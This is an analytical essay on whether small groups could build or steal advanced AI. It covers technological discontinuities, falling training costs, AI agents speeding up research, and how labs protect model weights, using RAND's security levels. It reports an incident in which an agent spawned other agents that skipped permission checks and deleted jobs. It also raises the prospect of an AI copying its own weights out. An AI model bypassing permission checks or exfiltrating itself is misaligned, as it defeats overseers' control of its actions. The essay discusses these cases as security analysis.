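The first flight across the Atlantic is the closest match to what Byrnes fears. Aircraft improved for 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the ocean, because none could fly far enough. When one could, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A new kind of AI could likewise improve for years while LLMs did everything better, then pass them by a wide margin. But people who followed aviation could see the range of aircraft growing. Grace says a careful observer of rockets could also have predicted the effect of the first intercontinental missiles on the record.

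AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is closer to an upper limit than an average. It is also the share of trends with a jump at any point in their history, which sometimes covers centuries. Large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or roughly a 1 percent chance over ten years. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. It also gives a hypothetical in which a closer look confirms a third of these as large and clear, leaving 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

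Only two of the 38 trends, chess and image recognition, came from AI, and neither jumped by ten years. AlexNet, the network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend. A change of method can therefore transform a field without a large jump in what its systems can do. However, 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had a jump at the time of at least one such change, so a visible jump would be a reason to expect faster progress.

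A rate of 1 percent in ten years is a sensible place to start, but it cannot rule out Byrnes's case. If he is right about the brain, AI differs from most technologies in having a working example far better than anything engineers can build. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a similar argument, that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, and finds it weak because people have invented many simple things and few caused large jumps. AI Impacts also questions the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, because evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and humans may owe much of their success to sharing ideas through language rather than to better individual brains. AI Impacts still treats the question as open.

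### Who would use the idea first

A new method could arrive soon without giving a small group any lasting advantage. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) estimates the timing with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form, if *a* years have passed since the last great change, the chance of another within *t* years is t / (a + t). The Transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the chance of a comparable change in the next three years is 3 / 12, or 25 percent. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after a little over five years.

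The rule uses no information about AI, and its answer depends on which past inventions count as great changes. Still, it is a useful reply to anyone who is confident that AGI is far off because it needs a new idea. It suggests only that a new method may come, not that the method will be cheap or make a sudden leap.

Alexander expects large companies to take over any new method, so even if a small group had the idea, a company would build the AGI. Most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the companies now have the chips. If LLMs stop improving, he predicts a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about, and then progress will continue from where it left off.

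But Alexander also says that companies won't risk pursuing new methods while LLMs keep improving. That leaves the search to outsiders, as Byrnes describes. Whether a company could catch up depends on whether Byrnes's two guesses are right. The inventors must go to someone who owns a large cluster if their method needs one, but if it needs ten chips and a few months of further work, they could finish before any company took them seriously.

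Present methods might also reach AGI first. The companies' models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about their limits. He doubts that even five years of ordinary AGIs would protect anyone, because a far more capable system could still outbid or overpower them. But it would need to be far ahead from the start, and companies running thousands of AI researchers would have a good chance of finding the same method at about the same time.

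### The urn and the atom

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not yet drawn a black ball, but Bostrom credits luck more than care, because people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

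Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industry to produce. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have controlled such common materials, and a few murderous people could have destroyed city after city. Physicists could not have known whether nuclear weapons would be this easy to make until they had done the research.

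Compute limits who can build AGI, much as uranium limits who can build a nuclear weapon. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10²² FLOP is enough, AGI would be close to an easy nuke once the method became known. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, about the compute that trained GPT-4, far fewer people could pay for it. The existence of the brain doesn't settle which figure is right, and Byrnes's compute estimate is the number in his argument that most needs better evidence.

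Nuclear weapons followed an unexpected discovery, but not immediately. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The first bomb took another six and a half years and an industrial project that, according to Grace, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Commenters on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* dispute how sudden this was. One thinks people attribute too much of the suddenness to the physics and forget the work of producing uranium and plutonium. Another objects to choosing measures and time periods until every historical jump disappears. The production work is the important part for a small group, because six physicists who understood fission could not have built a bomb without a state's resources, even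 if they had known exactly what to do.

In 1933, before fission was discovered, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could multiply and release enormous energy. He did not know which element would work, but he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After the discovery of fission, he asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that uranium released. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway in the spring of 1939, and within weeks German physicists had alerted their government.

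Szilard did better in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold measurements showing that pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water instead. The result stayed secret because only a few people knew it and they agreed not to share it. Research on new kinds of AI is far more open. Small experiments appear online every day, and Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate them. He does withhold some of his own ideas, though. When Shapira asked what a better learning method might look like, he declined to go into detail, saying "I don't think we're ready for next-paradigm AI yet."

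## How falling training costs widen the circle of possible builders

A small group may not have to wait for a wholly new learning method. Developers keep finding ways to train the same kind of model with less compute, so more people can afford a given level of ability each year. How quickly the circle widens depends mostly on the yearly efficiency gain, g. If a model of some fixed ability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, the compute needed for the same ability after t years is

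C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

With g = 3, a model that takes 900 units of compute today would take 300 in a year and 100 in two years. A group that can afford B FLOP can work out how long it must wait by setting C(t) equal to B:

t = log(C₀ / B) / log g

Researchers disagree widely about g. Their main estimates run from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

### Where the estimates come from

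Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others published the best-known estimate of how quickly training methods improve in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted curves that relate a model's loss to the scale of its training, then worked out how much less compute newer methods needed to reach the same loss. The compute needed halved roughly every eight months.

This figure covers pre-training only. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect post-training. His data show how much post-training can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, though Anthropic did not evaluate every model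 in the same way.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with benchmarks instead of loss, so their estimate includes gains from post-training. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They then related a model's ability A to its training compute F:

A = k log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models of one generation share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the models that set new records for ability, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year, a developer could therefore reach the same ability with log F lower by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

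The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold yearly gain, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 (no gain) to 50.

For a small group, the relevant rate is how fast the training compute needed to match existing models falls, which may be faster than progress among the leaders. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen levels of ability, Scher picked out every model that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it, then fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the lines implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 57 each year, rounded to 60 in the title. The median is 16. Scher forecast a factor of 20 for the following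 year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Followers know that the goal is possible, may know which methods worked, and can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The higher figures therefore partly reflect help from whoever reached the goal first.

One critic argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Many people believed the models' developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, almost any later model of equal ability would look like a great advance. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other objection, that the method was unstable, was still valid. Depending on the level of ability and the choice of models, the method gives anything from a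 15 percent gain to a gain of many thousand times. The two disagreed less than their arguments suggested. For the next year, the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold one.

Some of the apparent saving only moves the cost from training to use. Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. But it works through many intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the larger model.

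### A group with eight chips

Suppose that a group has eight H100 chips, two fewer than in Byrnes's scenario. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so assume that they run at 40 percent of their maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²³ FLOP a year

A small company could afford to rent eight H100s for a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a price of $73 for three hours, which comes to about $213,000 for a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today needs a thousand times more compute than the group has. For each estimate of g, the formula gives the number of years until the group could train such a model. The last column shows the same calculation for a group with ten times as many chips.

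| Yearly gain (g) | Source of the estimate | Wait with 8 chips | Wait with 80 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pre-training loss, 2012 to 2023 | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Benchmarks, leading models | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Catching up, median | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Catching up, weighted average | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

The waits in the table don't include the year of training, but they do assume that the group never gets better chips. Compute per dollar has been rising by about 30 percent a year, so with a constant budget the longest wait would fall from 6.3 years to 5.1.

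The remaining assumptions favour the group. The calculation assumes that the group knows the newest methods, which companies often keep secret, and has data as good as theirs. It also assumes that the group succeeds in a single run, because it leaves no compute for failed experiments. The most doubtful assumption is that g stays constant for years and is as large for a run of 10²³ FLOP as for one of 10²⁶.

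Meanwhile, the leading developers also improve. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A group with a fixed number of chips would gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods alone. It would fall another 0.25 units behind the leaders each year, even as it reached levels of ability that it couldn't reach before.

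Whether that gap protects anyone depends on the danger. If the leaders' stronger models have already found and repaired the flaws in important software, a newcomer with an older model can do less damage to it. But where no such defence exists, a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2030, however good the newest models were by then.

### How much compute the leaders use

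The 10²⁶ FLOP in the example is realistic. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than this, including some that set new records. Kaplan argues that recent gains in ability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, so training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

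Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute and that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

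At g = 3, a model that took three times as much compute would come within a small group's reach one year later, and one that took a third as much would do so one year earlier. At g = 60, the same difference would shift the date by only about three months. So if the catch-up estimates are anywhere near right, whether Nesov's guess is correct matters little.

The disclosure covers the training of released models, which is only part of the cost of developing them. A small group that learned the recipe for a Claude model would also need the training data that Anthropic produces with unreleased models such as Model 2, or a substitute for that data.

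Efficiency may now be improving faster than any of the estimates of g suggest. OpenAI published its own record of pre-training loss in November 2026, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so g has not necessarily risen sevenfold. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code, which may not be typical of other text. Radar Digital adds that measures of overall ability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree on why.

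### Finding a method and profiting from it

Small groups could discover some of the better methods themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Barnett read the paper that introduced each innovation and estimated the compute used in its experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 on eight H100s. They could also have developed about half if their total compute had instead been limited to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

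The Transformer is one of the innovations that needed little compute. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips, and the group in the example could repeat them in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing training among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

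Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers, so his count leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. He also left out innovations that companies have kept secret. Each idea therefore took more compute than he counted, though researchers with few chips might also have used them more carefully.

Research also requires increasing amounts of compute. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to take 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy eight H100s for ten years. Small groups could still find ideas that need little compute, but those would make up a shrinking share of discoveries.

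A group that finds or reads about a better method may still gain little from it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large training runs. They measure the benefit by dividing the compute the old method needs by the compute the new one needs for the same result. FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory, is compute-independent. Mixture of experts, which uses only a few parts of a large network for each word, is compute-dependent. It saves calculation but needs a lot of memory and fast connections between chips.

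The researchers tested the distinction by training small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. That fits the theory, but both models were tiny, so the experiment does not show how much the compute-dependent methods would help a commercial-scale model.

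A method classed as compute-dependent can still help a small group a lot, although it helps a large company more. Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer in this class because earlier designs did better in very small models. But their estimate of its benefit, 20 to 50 times, comes from the original translation experiments, one of which used only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The group in the example can do that much calculation in less than twenty minutes.

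This matters for g because researchers estimated it largely from models that were growing, and most of the gains Gundlach and colleagues studied depended on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer, compared with the design it replaced, is N times as efficient at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A company that switched in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to have made its algorithms ten times more efficient without any new ideas. A group that could not buy the chips would get none of that tenfold gain.

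Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small in AI companies' own figures. He guesses that they compare new methods with old ones every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. This is a reasonable answer for a company that already trains at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but a group at 10²³ still needs to know how much the latest methods save at its own scale. Ho and colleagues accept that the rate of progress may differ between small and large runs, but had too little data to check.

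A comparison of small models gives a slower rate. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, which leaves a factor of 100 for better methods, data and programming. He suspects that better training data, rather than a better learning algorithm, made the largest contribution. A hundredfold gain in seven years is about 1.9 times a year, so a thousandfold gain would take ten and a half years.

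GPT-2 was a weak model, and this is only one comparison. Scher's data include small models that caught up with much stronger ones far more quickly. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could account for part of the difference in speed. If it does, a small group would advance fastest through distillation, and would depend on someone else having trained the stronger model first.

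### AI agents as researchers

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could speed up the search for better methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

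A group that made its training code twice as fast would need half as many chips. But it could not keep doubling the speed, because a chip cannot exceed its full capacity, and well-written code has less waste to remove than the code in the test.

Anthropic gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the result did not transfer well to full-sized models. Even so, a small group could afford that, and would need far fewer experts than the same work used to take.

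Choosing what to study remains harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked models to suggest the next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice.

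The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

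nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun that year, offered a different explanation after METR's report came out. The speed-up of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, at a time when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models had a similar change of pace in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic had simply got the same benefit from training with rewards, a year later. That would make the doubling a one-off change, whereas research by AI could keep accelerating as the agents improve.

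If agents did double the speed of research, each year would bring two years of efficiency gains, so g would become g². A gain of 3 would become 9, and the eight-chip group's wait would fall from 6.3 years to 3.1. This is close to the largest effect such a doubling could have, because METR measured progress in ability, some of which came from other causes, and a method found inside a company helps a small group only if someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers it.

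The companies also keep their best agents to themselves, at least at first. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts from December include three more internal models, from August, September and November, and that the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released.

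Anyone can pay to use slightly weaker agents, and open-weight models are some months behind. But an agent that proposes a new training method still has to test it, and a company can run thousands of these tests at once on its own chips. The eight-chip group would have to stop training its model each time its agents tested a method.

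## Theft of model weights and the defences against it

Someone who steals a trained model doesn't need a new idea or the chips to train one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the compute to run a model. A thief who spent $78 million on running a stolen copy could therefore process more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, which is the design of the network that uses the weights, but RAND thinks people might be able to work that out from the weights.

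RAND's researchers focused on weights partly because a company has a better chance of protecting them than its other secrets. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. But a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs access to the file, because staff and customers can use the model through software that returns only its answers.

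### RAND's scale of protection

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the system that controls access, bypassing the main security system, using attacks specific to AI, gaining some access to data or networks, breaking in physically, compromising suppliers, and using human intelligence, which includes bribery and blackmail. The researchers looked for evidence that each suggested method had already been used successfully against a real computer system. Where they found none, they still included the method if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used secretly.

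An attacker needs only one route that works. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights to an employee with large debts.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by staff, time and money, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords and prompt updates |
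| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The security industry's usual best practice across the whole company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that protects the weights even while the model runs, strict limits on outbound traffic |
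| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete isolation from outside networks, specially designed hardware, very thorough vetting of staff |

Besides having more money than a syndicate, a state can intercept communications, compel companies to help it, and use access that its spies have built up over decades. RAND therefore expects less of SL5, its top security level. A system at a lower level should "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, while one at SL5 "could plausibly" stop most of the attackers SL5 is meant for.

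RAND's scale of security levels is based on expert judgement, so SL3 is only a rough standard. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six government security officials and 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, and some of them disagreed sharply. To estimate whether each class of attacker could use each attack route, RAND roughly averaged expert opinions, but most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. SL3 may also become less reliable over time, because RAND described attackers by their staff and budgets, and AI agents are changing what one person can do with $10,000.

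### How a slow connection protects a large file

Limits on outbound traffic use the size of the file against the thief. The time needed to copy a file over a network is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / speed in bits per second

A slower connection gives the developer more time to notice that a file is being copied. A 2-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, so an intruder could finish overnight. At 10 megabits a second it takes about 18.5 days, and an intruder who used only a tenth of that slower connection to avoid attention would need 185 days.

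A company can accept such a limit only where little other data has to leave the site. A token of text takes about four bytes, so if a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, 10 megabits a second is enough for about 6,000 users at once. A million users would need 1.6 gigabits a second, which is fast enough to copy out all the weights in under three hours. The company could divide its customers among many sites and limit each one separately, but every site would then hold a copy of the weights. A tight limit is much easier to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

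If software enforces the limit, an intruder who controls the software can lift it, so the strictest designs build it into the hardware. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and a 2-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. A thief might settle for a compressed copy. If a copy a quarter of the size still worked well enough, the 18.5 days would fall to 4.6.

In 2025, Anthropic limited outbound data, required two people to authorise sensitive actions, and restricted the software that employees' machines could run. It presented these measures as protection against non-state attackers.

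### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there had been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. RAND had already counted one clear leak of a leading model and a second, arguable one, neither of which could be undone. The two statements are compatible because both leaks came from people who had received the files with permission, rather than from a break-in.

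LLaMA, a family of language models, is the clear case of leaked weights. Meta announced the models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public message board, and copies spread too quickly for Meta to recall them. Within days, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. A more arguable case came in January 2024, when the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

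The LLaMA leak caused no catastrophe, and Meta soon began publishing its models' weights deliberately. But the leak happened because Meta had given the weights to many outsiders, so better protection of its own systems would not have prevented it. Security for a dangerous model therefore includes deciding who may hold a copy.

The absence of a confirmed break-in is only weak evidence that break-ins are rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a foreign intelligence service that succeeded would keep quiet about it. Even if the chance of a successful theft were 10 percent a year and half of all thefts eventually became public, the chance of hearing about none in three years would be 0.95³, or about 86 percent.

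Several incidents in 2026 came close to exposing the companies' secrets, but there was no sign that anyone had stolen model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw on an outside platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, until a tip in April alerted the company. Because they could only send questions to the model and never had its weights, Anthropic could end their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

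On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026), and the engineer later pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone could pick up plans and technical ideas, which are easier to steal than a weights file of several terabytes.

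The same month, a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

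Both sides may be right about how serious the intrusion was. Business systems are far removed from the weights, so the intrusion does not show that the agents could have stolen a model. But salary records and private messages would help a foreign intelligence service decide which employee to approach. The speed is also worrying, because agents that work through the night can let a small team do the work of a larger one. RAND's classes of attacker are based on the assumption that attackers need people.

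AI companies expect spies. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they were recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, said that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries.

### How well the leading companies protect their models

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of what it protects against under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is distinct from RAND's SL3. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude from the standard's protections all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days after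 the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

In August 2026, Anthropic stated the limits of its defences more plainly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a computer security commentary, summarises the relevant appendix. The company aims to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that attack with chains of previously unknown flaws, as out of scope. This means it does not claim that its defences would stop these attackers, though they might still slow them down. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against them.

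Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outbound traffic, two-person approval for access to weights, separated networks, and hourly re-login for people with special privileges in its cloud systems. It blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The redactions are understandable because the caveats would help a thief, but they prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

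The company also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies, and each one gives attackers another target. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers become more capable. Better safeguards on the public service also give criminals who can no longer get dangerous answers from it more reason to want a copy without filters.

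One incident in Anthropic's report suggests that the company's monitoring of its own systems has gaps. An employee whose AI use was not automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. Nothing suggests that the agents tried to copy weights, but a human insider could have exploited the same gap in monitoring.

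An AI agent could itself steal the weights. Anthropic argues that a current model that tried to copy itself out would probably be caught, but Mowshowitz is not convinced that this will be true of future models. He adds that losing Model 2, the strong model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, would be "extremely bad".

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

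Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is fair, because the rating depends on fine detail and outside reviewers may miss controls that a company keeps secret. They may equally miss mistakes like the unmonitored agents. But the objection mostly affects whether the company is slightly above or slightly below SL3. The reviewers and Anthropic agree that the company could not stop a capable state.

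Anthropic's own description fits the lower rating. RAND's third class of attackers includes insiders as well as criminal syndicates, and Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore defend itself very well against online criminals and still fall short of SL3.

Reviewers have also given low grades to the companies' broader safety commitments. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated the risk management of five leading developers and found none better than "weak". Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also ranked Anthropic first that summer, with a C+. These grades are more than a year old and cover published policies on many kinds of risk, so they are poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model's weights.

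Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for disclosing so many embarrassing failures, but calls its decision to leave states out of scope "no good." He says he takes such policies seriously but no longer literally, because he expects companies to change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. The May 2025 footnote is a good example. Anthropic did publish the change, though, and it had a commitment to amend only because it had put one in writing.

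### Preparing for a determined state

Moving from SL3 to SL5 would take years, even for a company willing to pay for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote a first draft of the SL5 requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

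The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained security teams. A company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre to contain the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, or add a security feature to a chip that a supplier has already designed.

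Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside this network, the weights would be kept in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only software that had passed tests and carried a cryptographic signature could run there. A physical limit on outbound traffic would hold even if every other protection failed, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Staff could enter the most sensitive areas only after deep vetting, and always in pairs.

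Model weights are particularly hard to protect on AI chips, because a chip has to hold them in readable form while it calculates. An attacker who controls the surrounding computer may be able to copy them from there. The draft calls for chips that can block the rest of the computer from accessing their memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and chipmakers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. AI companies would have to negotiate new features with their suppliers years before they needed them.

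Thiergart and colleagues also identify problems that no company can solve with money alone. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an adversary has prepared to corrupt a model. Private employers may be unable to vet staff well enough without a government's help, because they lack its legal powers and its information about foreign intelligence services. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

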